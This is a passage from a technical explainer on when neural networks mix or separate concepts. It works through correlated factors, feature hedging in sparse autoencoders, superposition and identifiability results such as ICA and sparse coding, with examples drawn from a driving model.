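The theorem may be more relevant to the frozen feature extractor, which learned to give each box a single name. This task is closer to the classification Reizinger and colleagues describe, and could help explain why the labelled units for red lights and cars produced sensible maps.

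## What happens when concepts occur together or outnumber the units?

Images and action labels allow a network to mix concepts but don't favor mixing. When concepts tend to occur together or outnumber the units, however, a mixture can fit the data better.

### Correlated factors

Concepts often occur together in photographs. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lantern photographs had dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned to treat darkness as evidence of a jack-o'-lantern. Classical statistical methods can't be relied on to separate such concepts. Principal component analysis finds directions whose values are uncorrelated, and independent component analysis looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. The values for jack-o'-lanterns and darkness are correlated, so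 the directions for these two concepts can't meet either requirement.

Researchers had mostly tested disentanglement methods on datasets with independent factors. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained the six VAE methods from Locatello and colleagues' study on correlated factors instead. They picked one pair of factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, and chose training images whose values for the two lay close to a line. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination (a, b) was proportional to

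exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²)

so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. All other factors varied independently. The study covered 4,260 models, of which 2,880 had no supervision.

Träuble and colleagues then scored how hard it was to separate the two factors using the models' units. A higher score means more entanglement:

| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
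| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The typical score for pairs that stayed independent was about 0.09 on Shapes3D, 0.13 on dSprites and 0.16 on MPI3D. Strong correlation therefore had a large effect on Shapes3D and a small one on the other two.

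Of the 180 models trained on Shapes3D images with the strongest correlation between size and angle, the one with the best DCI score still mixed the two. One unit increased both, and another moved them in opposite directions, much like the rotated code for redness and size. Träuble and colleagues warn that the usual scores can fail to reflect this mixing, because they cover all the factors and only one pair is entangled.

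A VAE mixes concepts that occur together partly because it generates images by drawing each unit's value independently. If one unit stood for size and another for angle, it would often generate large objects at small angles, which are rare in the training data. Träuble and colleagues proved that when the factors are dependent and the model draws its units independently, it can match the data exactly only if its units are entangled. Their main argument is that if each unit depended on a single factor, independent units would imply independent factors, which contradicts the assumption.

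This result goes further than the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because the clean code does worse than the mixed one rather than equally well. However, its proof assumes a model that draws its units independently, which neither a SENN nor the driving model does.

The mixed units still held the information. The Shapes3D model could rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and its codes for them extended the pattern of its codes for familiar combinations. A few labels were therefore enough to undo much of the mixing. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression on the two entangled units cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels improved the first figure only to 0.15. The linear repair failed in some other cases, such as when a factor like colour had no natural order. Training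 on pairs of images that differed in just one factor also largely prevented the mixing, even though the pairs had no labels for which factor had changed.

A method that doesn't require independent units may cope better with correlated concepts. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) rewards units that still produce valid images when combined with units from other pictures. Its DCI score on Shapes3D was 0.84 with independent factors and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. These results are encouraging, but each figure comes from only three training runs, and a problem with a single pair could go unnoticed in the DCI score.

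### One unit for signals and signs

The Shapes3D models had enough units for every factor but still mixed the correlated ones. When units are scarce, a network can benefit from mixing factors even if its loss doesn't reward independence.

Suppose that 40% of street scenes contain a traffic signal and 10% contain a traffic sign, and that a sign appears only where there is also a signal. Write each scene as x = (signal, sign), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. An autoencoder with a single unit computes u = w·x, where w is a direction of length 1, and rebuilds the scene as uw. The squared error for one scene is |x|² − (w·x)², and the average over all scenes is

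0.5 − wᵀMw

where 0.5 is the average number of objects per scene and M is the matrix with rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The diagonal entries of M are how often each object appears, and the other two are how often both appear together.

A pure signal direction, w = (1, 0), gives wᵀMw = 0.4 and leaves an error of 0.100. The best direction is the one that makes wᵀMw as large as possible, which is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues solve

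λ² − 0.5λ + 0.03 = 0

and the larger one is (0.5 + √0.13)/2 ≈ 0.430, so the lowest possible error is 0.070. The first row of the eigenvector equation, 0.4w₁ + 0.1w₂ = λw₁, gives w₂ ≈ 0.303w₁. Scaled to length 1, the direction is about (0.957, 0.290).

| Scene | Share of scenes | Error, pure direction | Error, best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Signal only | 30% | 0 | 0.084 |
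| Signal and sign | 10% | 1 | 0.445 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The mixture makes a small error in the scenes with only a signal, but it more than halves the large error in the scenes with both a signal and a sign, so its total squared error is lower. If signs accompanied three-quarters of the signals instead of a quarter, the best direction would be about (0.76, 0.65), a nearly even mixture.

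### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this blending in *Feature Hedging*. They studied *sparse autoencoders*, which have many code units but let only a few be active at once. Researchers use them to split a trained network's activations into concept vectors. One of the paper's examples uses the same probabilities as the signals and signs example, and a mixture again had the lowest loss.

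They also trained autoencoders with a single unit on artificial activations containing two concepts with orthogonal directions. Each autoencoder could add a *bias*, a fixed vector that is the same for every input. The unit mainly learned concept 1, and how much of concept 2 it took in depended on how the two occurred together:

| Relation | Chance of concept 2 with / without concept 1 | What the unit learned | Did a stronger sparsity penalty help? |
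|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | Concept 1 only | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 20% / 0% | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2 | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% / 10% | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2 | Yes |
| Anti-correlated | 10% / 20% | Concept 1 minus some of concept 2 | No |

In the hierarchical case, the unit's similarity to concept 2 was about a quarter of its similarity to concept 1. In the independent case, concept 2 ended up in the bias with a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency.

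A sparsity penalty discourages mixing only when mixing makes the unit active more often. With positive correlation, a unit that includes some of concept 2 also responds when concept 2 appears alone, and a strong enough penalty outweighs the benefit of mixing. In the hierarchical case, concept 2 never appears alone, so the mixed unit is active exactly as often as the pure one. In the anti-correlated case, the unit subtracts some of concept 2, which doesn't make it active more often either.

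Once it had a second unit, the autoencoder recovered the two concepts perfectly in both correlated cases, even with a weak sparsity penalty. Mixing here therefore required both correlation and too few units, whereas correlation alone had caused it in the VAEs.

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues needed an indirect measure. They reasoned that a unit that has taken in part of another concept should give it up once that concept gets a unit of its own. Their measure takes four steps:

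1. Train a sparse autoencoder, then make a copy with 64 extra units.
2. Train both versions further on the same text.
3. For each old unit, take the difference between its direction in the two versions and measure how much of that difference lies along the new units' directions.
4. Subtract the amount that 64 random directions would give, and average over the old units.

A result above zero indicates hedging. The tests used activations from Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, and autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 units. Hedging fell as width increased but never reached zero, and it was much greater in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 units or fewer. *Feature absorption*, in which a specific unit takes over some of a general unit's cases, instead gets worse with width. Autoencoders that penalised the sum of their values showed less hedging than those with a fixed budget of active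 units, which fits the benefit of the penalty in the positively correlated toy case.

Part of the decline with width probably comes from the measure itself. Adding 64 units to 128 is a major change, but when 64 are added to 65,536, most of the old units contain nothing related to the new ones, so they lose nothing and bring the average down. The toy experiments are better evidence that width matters, because their true concepts are known. The above-zero result at the largest width is still informative, because this effect pushes the average toward zero.

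In one example, a new unit responded to style sheets in web pages. The old unit that lost the most in that direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that pages often use to link style sheets. This looks like the hierarchical case, because style sheets are only one of the things that pages link using "rel".

### Correlation or joint occurrence?

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that blending depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. They consider an autoencoder with two units and three concepts, i, j and k. It can give j and k a unit each and ignore i, or it can use one unit for "i and j together" and the other for k. When both units may be active at once, they show that the joint unit leaves a smaller error if

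P(i and j) > P(j without i)

which means that more than half of the inputs with j also contain i. Two independent concepts meet this condition if i is present in over half of all inputs. Two rare concepts can be strongly correlated and still fail it.

Mencattini and colleagues disagree with Chanin and colleagues partly because they leave out the bias. Without one, independent concepts can mix even in the signal-and-sign calculation. If signals and signs kept the same frequencies but were independent, they would still appear together in 4% of scenes, and the best direction would be about (0.99, 0.13). A bias can absorb the average scene, so only the covariance matters, and it is zero for independent concepts. This explains why Chanin and colleagues found a pure unit in the independent case.

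Mencattini and colleagues also assume that a unit includes a concept fully or not at all. Under their condition, signals and signs would stay separate, because only a quarter of the scenes with a signal also have a sign, which is below the one-half threshold. But a unit that includes 0.29 of the sign does better than a pure one. The threshold therefore applies to complete merging, and partial blending can help even when concepts occur together much less often.

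Their analysis also puts a price on purity. In their toy model, an autoencoder with only pure units satisfies

error + average number of active units = average number of concepts present

The pure signal unit has an error of 0.1, plus 0.4 for how often it is active, for a total of 0.5. The best mixed direction is active just as often but has an error of 0.07, so its total is 0.47. A pure code can match that lower error only by activating more units. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing mixing without a trade-off requires changing the training data rather than the architecture. They acknowledge that their model is very simplified, and adding units did reduce mixing in Chanin and colleagues' toy cases.

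### Superposition

With superposition, a network that has more concepts than units can still read each of them back. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks. Suppose that two concepts, a and b, are each present in 5% of images, independently of each other, and the network has one unit for both. It can store

h = a − b

and recover a by replacing negative values of h with zero, and b by doing the same to −h. If only one concept is present, both readings are correct. If both are present at equal strength, h is zero and the network misses them, but this happens in only 0.25% of images. A unit reserved for a would miss b in 5%.

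Storing more concepts than there are dimensions depends on the concepts being rare. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

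*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as dividing a limited capacity among concepts. A concept's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, and the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Each concept in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, and each in a pentagon has 2/5. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), the condition for a concept to share dimensions in the 2022 paper's model is a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. A yes-or-no concept that is present with probability p has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, so sharing can help if the concept is present in fewer than about 21% or more than about 79% of inputs.

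If concepts that occur together were stored in opposite directions, they would cancel out. Elhage and colleagues found that networks generally gave correlated concepts orthogonal directions if possible, and otherwise placed them side by side. When there was too little room even for that, the network merged them. For two correlated concepts a and b, it stored only (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference between them.

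One experiment used three pairs of concepts in two dimensions, where the members of a pair were always present or absent together. All six concepts kept their own directions when each pair was present less than about 5% of the time. As the pairs became more common, the two concepts in each pair merged into a single direction, one pair after another, and all three pairs had merged by about 25%. Principal component analysis would find the same merged directions, and the signal-and-sign unit is an uneven version of such a direction.

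These experiments used artificial concepts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used real patterns of co-occurrence. Its concepts were the 10,000 most common words in a set of Wikipedia articles, after removing words such as "the". Each training example recorded which of these words appeared in a passage, and an autoencoder had to store that list in far fewer dimensions. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the autoencoder had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but became clear again when the researchers added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

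The overlap between related words was useful. The autoencoder's estimate for word i has the form

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

with negative results set to zero. Here fⱼ is 1 if word j is present, wⱼ is its direction, bᵢ is a bias, and the sum runs over all the other words. In the case of rare, unrelated concepts, the sum is noise for the network to filter out. But if "December" appears in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to appear too, so the overlap between them improves the estimate for "Christmas". Weight decay encourages this arrangement because it needs smaller weights than keeping every word separate.

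Prieto and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions a network had for storing 12 artificial concepts, whose correlations formed a circle like those between months. With fewer than six dimensions, the concepts' directions formed a circle. With six to ten, the network stored the concepts in opposite pairs, and with 12, each concept had its own orthogonal direction. Having enough room for every concept removed the mixing, as it did in Chanin and colleagues' toy cases.

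### Mixing by accident

Units can also mix unrelated concepts when there are enough units for each concept to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) traces this to a network's random initial weights. By chance, one unit may start out as the best match for two concepts, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Training strengthens each concept's best match, and a sparsity penalty weakens the others, so the unit can end up representing both.

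With n concepts and m units, the expected number of such units is about n²/(4m). There are about n²/2 pairs of concepts, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting out with the same best unit. In about half of these cases, the two weights have opposite signs, so the concepts can share the unit without interfering. For 256 concepts, the formula predicts 64 mixed units in a network with 256 units and still predicts four in a network with 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues found close agreement when they trained networks of these sizes.

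Every example in that experiment contained exactly one concept, so two concepts sharing a unit never occurred together. If they often did, their opposite weights on that unit would cancel, and the loss would push them into separate units. This accidental mixing is therefore most likely for concepts that rarely occur together.

### Which explanation fits the driving model?

Shi and colleagues point out that you can't tell why a unit is mixed from the unit alone. Sawada and Nakamura did not test what caused the unit to respond to signs, signals and cars, so any explanation is an inference.

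Feature hedging seems to fit best among the explanations based on co-occurrence and a shortage of units. Signs, signals and waiting cars often appear together at junctions, and Xu and colleagues selected clips with more than five vehicles. The model also had only nine unsupervised units for everything its labelled concepts didn't cover. Superposition of rare concepts fits less well because it tends to combine things that seldom occur together, and cars were common in these clips. The same objection applies to the accidental mixing that Lecomte and colleagues produced, although an unlucky starting point could matter in other ways.

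The hedging explanation has two difficulties. First, the calculation behind it assumes that the network has to rebuild its input, while the driving model only had to let a discriminator match concept values to images. A blend of things that vary together could plausibly help with matching too, but this is a guess. Second, hedging affects concepts that lack a unit of their own, and the model had labelled units for all three. Those units may have captured the concepts imperfectly, though, since the average concept score was only 0.342.

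The action labels could have produced the same mixture, because a sign, a signal and a car ahead can all be reasons to stop. Retraining the model with more unsupervised units could help tell these explanations apart. If a shortage of units caused the mixture, adding units should weaken it, but the action labels would still allow one unit to combine several reasons to stop.

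## Which added assumptions make separation provable?

Adding units to the driving model might reduce the mixing, but it couldn't guarantee separate concepts, because images alone can't rule out mixtures, however large the network is. A guarantee requires an assumption that the separate concepts satisfy and every mixture of them violates. Researchers have found such assumptions about how concepts vary, how they change the image and how many are active at once. They have also proved guarantees for images that come with extra information, such as their order in time.

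### Independent factors and linear mixing

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) assumes that the observed values are weighted sums of independent factors, that at most one factor is Gaussian, and that the mixing can be undone. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that, under these assumptions, weighted sums of the observations that are independent of one another must be the original factors, possibly reordered and rescaled.

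Take two independent factors a and b, each spread evenly over a range and scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and the familiar mixture

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The average of uv is zero, so u and v are uncorrelated. Principal component analysis, which only removes correlations, therefore can't rule this mixture out. The squares are more revealing. If u and v were independent, the average of u²v² would be 1 × 1 = 1. But

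u²v² = (a² − b²)²/4

and the average of a⁴ is 1.8 for an evenly spread factor, so the average of u²v² is (1.8 + 1.8 − 2)/4 = 0.4. The mixed units are therefore dependent, and ICA rejects them. For two Gaussian factors the average of a⁴ is 3, which gives (3 + 3 − 2)/4 = 1, and this test can't detect the mixture.

The general proof uses a theorem by Georges Darmois. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that contributes to both must be Gaussian. Any rotation that mixes factors spreads at least two of them over several units, and if those units are independent, the spread factors must be Gaussian. Allowing at most one Gaussian factor therefore rules out such rotations. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, adds that if several factors are Gaussian, one can mix them with each other without mixing the others.

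The values in a network's later layers might be weighted sums of factors such as redness and size, even though pixels are not. Leemann and colleagues therefore apply Comon's result to a trained network's layer, assuming that each factor already has a concept vector there. Reizinger and colleagues proved that some classifiers learn such a layer, but the vectors still have to be found. ICA may not work for this because it assumes independent factors, and the factors in Reizinger and colleagues' theorem lie on a sphere, so they can't be independent.

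The independence assumption is also the main obstacle in street scenes. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) examines how far it can be relaxed. In general, separation is still provable if knowing one factor doesn't change the average of any other. If this holds in only one direction for some pair, many rotations preserve the condition and the guarantee is lost. The relaxed condition doesn't help much with concepts that are either present or absent. The average of such a concept is its probability, so for any two of them the condition amounts to independence.

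### Effects on different pixels

Leemann and colleagues replaced independence with assumptions about how factors change a picture. They again assume that the layer contains a concept vector for each factor and has as many dimensions as there are factors. They also assume that the network ignores any change in the picture that no factor could cause. The task is then to find the right weighted sums of the layer's values.

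Their stronger assumption is *disjoint mechanisms*, which means each pixel in an image depends on at most one factor. For example, one factor might control a bird's wings and another its legs. The pixels each factor affects can differ from image to image.

Their first theorem is that each unit tracks one factor if the factors have disjoint effects and the new units also respond to disjoint sets of pixels, even in a single image. A unit that mixes two factors responds to the regions of both, and two units that share a factor overlap. Leaving out a factor would lose information, so with equal numbers of units and factors, the units can avoid overlap only if each factor has its own unit. The argument doesn't depend on how the factors are distributed, so they can be correlated or Gaussian.

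The weaker assumption, *independent mechanisms*, comes from Gresele and colleagues. It allows two factors to change the same pixels as long as their effects are orthogonal: the products of the two changes at each pixel must add up to zero across the image. For example, raising a grey bar on a black background brightens the pixels at its top edge and darkens those at its bottom edge, while making the bar lighter brightens both edges. The products at the two edges have opposite signs and cancel.

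Orthogonality in one image isn't enough to exclude mixtures. Let L be the brightness of the left half of the sky and R that of the right half:

| Unit | Response to the left half | Response to the right half |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 |
| (L + R)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (L − R)/√2 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The last two units overlap, so the first theorem excludes them. But their products, 0.5 and −0.5, sum to zero, so the units are as orthogonal as L and R. Leemann and colleagues illustrate this exception with "left sky" and "right sky", which one could equally replace with "upper sky" and "lower sky". The rival pair here is instead the sky's overall brightness and the difference in brightness between its halves.

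A second image can rule out the mixed units. If the unit for L responds twice as strongly in that image and the unit for R responds as before, the mixed units' products add up to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the mixed units are no longer orthogonal. The second theorem therefore requires the units to be orthogonal in two images, and each factor's response must change by a different ratio from one image to the other. The theorem doesn't apply when two factors always respond in the same proportion, as the halves of the sky do.

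Leemann and colleagues first checked both theorems on two datasets of artificial images, and the results matched the theory. In one dataset, three bars changed shade and a fourth moved up and down, each in its own region and with equal strength. The disjoint method recovered the factors perfectly and the orthogonal method failed. In the other dataset, a single bar changed in colour, width and vertical position, and only the orthogonal method worked.

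They then trained four kinds of variational autoencoder on Shapes3D images with one correlated pair of factors (σ = 0.4), using three different pairs. In the best case, a β-VAE with correlated floor and background colours, the DCI scores were:

| Code | DCI score |
|---|---|
| The network's own units | 0.497 |
| After principal component analysis | 0.263 |
| After ICA | 0.574 |
| After the orthogonal method | 0.617 |
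| After the disjoint method | 0.641 |

The disjoint method's average improvement over all twelve combinations of network and pair was much smaller, at about 0.05, and in one case the method lowered the score from 0.712 to 0.556. Leemann and colleagues point out that small differences can matter, because the score covers all six factors and only some are badly mixed.

In a separate experiment, they applied the methods to a classifier with a six-unit layer, trained to sort the same kind of images into eight classes:

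| DCI score | Strong correlation (σ = 0.1) | Weaker correlation (σ = 0.2) | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own units | 0.238 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| ICA | 0.409 | 0.311 | 0.652 |
| Orthogonal method | 0.295 | 0.333 | 0.266 |
| Disjoint method | 0.435 | 0.392 | 0.369 |

ICA was far ahead when no factors were correlated. The classes formed separate clusters, so the distribution was very different from a Gaussian, which is what ICA needs. With correlation the disjoint method was best, but it never came close to 0.652. A user without labels would find it hard to know which situation applied. (Scores for both methods were higher at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 0.2. Leemann and colleagues suggest that two very strongly correlated factors behave almost like one, which makes the problem easier.)

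Leemann and colleagues also extracted 30 concepts from a network trained on bird photographs. One of these ranked the birds from black to white, which matches an annotated attribute. Nobody knows the true factors behind these photographs, so they could not compute a DCI score. They acknowledge that real images rarely meet their assumptions exactly and that the results depend on how badly the images violate them.

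Disjointness might not have prevented the driving model's mixture, although it seems well suited to signs, signals and cars, which occupy different pixels. The model had only nine unsupervised units, and a street scene has many more factors. One unit could respond to signs, signals and cars while the others responded to different parts of the picture, without any two units overlapping. The theorem rules this out only when there are as many units as factors.

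### Orthogonal effects and all combinations

Simon and colleagues don't start by assuming that concept vectors exist. Their generator can be nonlinear, but it must be invertible and so smooth that its behaviour around one point determines it everywhere. The factors are identifiable if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and their effects are orthogonal. The orthogonality assumption replaces ICA's assumption of linear mixing.

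Their second result allows dependent factors. Each factor must have a bounded range, and every combination of values must be possible, however rare. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. The result also has a technical condition: if varying each factor separately leaves the directions of the factors' effects unchanged, varying several together must too.

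To see what each requirement contributes, let every factor control the brightness of one pixel and consider three mixtures:

| Mixture | Orthogonal effects? | All combinations possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference of two evenly spread factors | Yes | No |
| The four-step mixture behind the impossibility theorem | No | Yes |
| Sum and difference of two Gaussian factors | Yes | Yes, but with unbounded ranges |

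In the first row, the sum reaches its maximum only when both factors do, so a maximal sum never occurs with a nonzero difference. This also resolves the "left sky, right sky" exception if the two halves can take every combination of brightness.

The mixture in the second row converts the factors to Gaussian values, rotates them and converts them back. The new factors can take the same combinations of values as the old ones, but the conversions stretch the values unevenly. When the old factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the effects of the new factors have a cosine similarity of −0.68, whereas orthogonal effects would have a similarity of 0. Requiring a bounded range excludes the third row.

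The impossibility theorem still holds, because the mixture in the second row produces exactly the same images as the original factors. Simon and colleagues exclude this mixture by definition, so their result doesn't show that the concepts people use have orthogonal effects. Dusk and heavy cloud both darken most of a street scene, so their effects are probably close to parallel, yet people distinguish them easily.

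The proof for dependent factors relies on the edges of the range. With two factors, the possible combinations fill a square once each factor is rescaled. Another pair of factors that meets the same requirements also fills a square, and any map between the two pairs must take edges to edges and corners to corners. Only one factor varies along an edge, so there can be no mixing there. Two edges meet at each corner, so mixing is ruled out in both directions there, and the smoothness and the technical condition extend this result to the whole square. The argument depends on combinations of extreme values, which may be very rare in a real dataset when factors are strongly correlated.

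Simon and colleagues tested their results on artificial data from two kinds of generator, with three, six or nine factors that were either independent or dependent. They trained *normalizing flows*, which are invertible networks that model a dataset's distribution, with and without a penalty on non-orthogonal effects. They ran each combination 30 times, and the resulting 720 models all fit the data about equally well. The models without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often came close to perfect recovery, even when the factors were dependent. Since the data met the assumptions by design, this supports the proofs but doesn't show that photographs meet the assumptions.

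Another experiment removed orthogonality from a β-VAE. A β-VAE normally gives each unit separate noise, which Rolínek and colleagues had found to favour orthogonal effects. Simon and colleagues used a more flexible noise distribution but kept the pressure for independent units. The flexible version can match the target distribution more closely, so it should have done at least as well if independence were what separates factors. Instead, switching to flexible noise lowered the average DCI score over ten seeds from 0.535 to 0.184 on Shapes3D and from 0.188 to 0.098 on dSprites. The ordinary β-VAE's scores on Shapes3D varied widely (±0.30), but four other disentanglement scores also fell on both datasets. This is fairly strong evidence that orthogonality matters, although the flexible noise could have affected training in other ways.

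The penalty is hard to apply to large images because it depends on how every pixel changes with every factor. Simon and colleagues say that applying it efficiently is an important open problem.

### Few active concepts

Concepts can also be easier to separate when only some of them appear in each input, as in a street scene. The sparsity penalty in a SENN could still favour a mixture if two concepts often occurred together, but a strict limit on the number of active concepts can support a guarantee of separation.

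In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Chandler Squires and Pradeep Ravikumar (2026) give a general method for proving such guarantees, which they call the *intersection theorem*. Suppose two models explain the same data with different concepts. Under fairly broad conditions, some function translates one model's concept values into the other's. This translation has to pass two tests:

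- The translated values must still satisfy the assumptions about how concepts vary.
- The generator that uses them must still satisfy the assumptions about how concepts produce the data.

The concepts are identifiable if only reordering and rescaling pass both tests. In ICA, for example, only linear translations pass the second test. If every factor has variance one, independence narrows these to rotations and reflections, and the limit of at most one Gaussian factor rules out those that mix factors.

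Squires and Ravikumar use their theorem to rederive a classic result on *sparse coding*, in which the values in a layer are a weighted sum of concept vectors and at most s concepts are active at once. There can be more concepts than dimensions. The result requires every set of 2s concept vectors to be *linearly independent*, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

Suppose three concepts in two dimensions have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If only one concept is active at a time, every point lies on one of three lines, which identifies the concept. But if two can be active, the point (1, 1) could mean either the first two concepts together or the third alone at a strength of 1.41. The number 2s comes from comparing two explanations of the same point. Each uses at most s vectors, so subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2s vectors that adds up to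 zero. If those vectors are linearly independent, the two explanations must be identical.

That shows how to read the concepts when their vectors are known. The vectors are also identifiable, because mixing concepts would break the limit of s active concepts. With s = 1, a scene with only a red light has one active concept, but it would have two in the rotated code (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2. For larger s, a concept is what all the permitted combinations containing it have in common. A valid translation must turn these combinations into other permitted combinations, whose common part is again a single concept.

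This argument assumes that every set of up to s concepts can occur and that no scene contains more than s. The driving model allowed at most seven of its nine unsupervised units to be active, but that limit on the network doesn't mean the scenes were made from nine concepts with at most seven present at once.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result that doesn't require knowing the number of concepts beforehand. Its method recovers the smallest set of concepts that explains the data, also assuming a limit on how many concepts each example contains.

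### Why ordinary sparse autoencoders lack the guarantee

A sparse autoencoder uses the same weighted sum and limits the number of active units, but its training does not enforce linear independence. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking for it after training. An exact check is too slow for large networks, but faster tests can sometimes confirm independence. Even a positive result would establish uniqueness only among models that also meet the condition.

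*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) identifies further problems. Most of these networks allow only positive values, so they often learn two nearly opposite vectors for what could be one concept with positive and negative values. Exactly opposite vectors are linearly dependent, which violates the condition even when s = 1. The encoder is also usually a single simple layer, which may be unable to find the right combination of active concepts even if the decoder has the right vectors.

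Nelson and colleagues also prove that fixing the concept vectors isn't always enough. For some sets of vectors, for every encoder there is another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different units on some inputs. They give conditions that largely prevent this. One is that the vectors of concepts found in any two inputs are close to orthogonal. Their result guarantees that separate training runs will agree, but it doesn't establish that the units match the true concepts, which nobody knows for a real network.

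Sparse autoencoders do better when concepts are extremely rare. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they can recover the true concepts completely as the chance of any concept being present approaches zero, if there are enough units and the concept vectors don't reinforce one another. In that limit, almost every example with any concept has only one. The driving clips were nearly the opposite, because Xu and colleagues had selected crowded scenes.

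### Pairs of images, time and labels

Extra information about the images, such as pairs that differ in only a few factors, can rule out mixtures directly. Suppose only an object's redness changes, by 1. One unit changes by 1 in a separate code, while both units change by 0.71 in the rotated code. A method that minimises the number of units that change will therefore favour the separate code, even for Gaussian factors. The pairs must vary enough to distinguish every factor from the others. Leemann and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Locatello and others as an example of this approach. Similar pairs largely prevented mixing in Träuble and colleagues' experiments.

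Another kind of assumption involves a variable recorded with each image. Gresele and colleagues list a time stamp, a class label and the environment where the data was collected as examples. The factors must usually be independent once this variable is known, even if they are correlated overall. Their distribution must also change with the variable's value.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extended the intersection theorem to such data. They compare environments using the logarithm of the ratio between the concepts' probability densities in each. Take redness r and size s, two independent Gaussian factors with variance one, and a second environment in which the standard deviation of r is 2. The log ratio is

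3r²/8 − ln 2

which depends on redness alone. Written in terms of the rotated units u and v, it becomes

3(u² + 2uv + v²)/16 − ln 2.

If u and v were independent in both environments, this would be a function of u plus a function of v. The uv term makes that impossible, so the second environment rules out the rotation. Doubling both standard deviations wouldn't help, because the ratio would then depend on r² + s², which equals u² + v² and has no uv term.

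Time order can provide both kinds of information. Neighbouring video frames form pairs in which some factors stay the same, and different parts of a recording can serve as environments.

Labels are the most direct remedy. If a concept is an exact weighted sum of nine units, nine labelled images are enough to determine the weights, provided their codes are linearly independent. Träuble and colleagues needed more in practice, but 100 labels removed much of the mixing from their Shapes3D models. However, labels separate only the concepts that people have named and annotated.

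### Do street scenes meet the assumptions?

Three ordinary features of traffic violate many of these assumptions. One object can hide another, a working signal is never red and green at once, and some signs may appear only at junctions. This table assumes separate concepts for red, green, signs and junctions:

| Assumption | One object hides another | Never red and green at once | Signs only at junctions |
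|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, linear mixing | Nonlinear in the pixels | Violated | Violated |
| Disjoint effects | Violated at the edges | Compatible | Compatible for sign and signal, less clear for "junction" |
| Orthogonal effects, all combinations | Violated at some edges | Violated | Violated |
| Sparse coding, all combinations up to s | Not additive in the pixels | Violated if s is at least 2 | Violated |
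| Pairs that differ in few factors | Some changes are invisible | Red and green often change together | Compatible |

If a lorry hides a stop sign completely, the picture is the same whether or not the sign is there, so no method could recover the sign from the picture alone. All of these guarantees need the data to determine the factors, so they can't cover that case. Partial occlusion is less of a problem for disjointness, because most pixels show only the object in front and only the few along its edge combine both objects.

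One could replace "red" and "green" with a single factor for the signal's colour, so that every colour could occur with every kind of car or weather. But then no unit would stand for "red light" alone. The theorems of Leemann and colleagues and of Simon and colleagues also concern factors that vary continuously, whereas colour here is a choice between separate values. Most driving concepts raise the same difficulty because they are either present or absent.

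Nelson and colleagues use a weaker condition than requiring every combination. For any two concepts, the data must include two examples that share only the first concept. It must also include two examples that share no concepts, one containing the first concept and the other containing the second. Red and green signals can meet this condition, because two scenes with red lights needn't have anything else in common. Signs found only at junctions can't meet it, because any two scenes with a sign also share the concept "junction".

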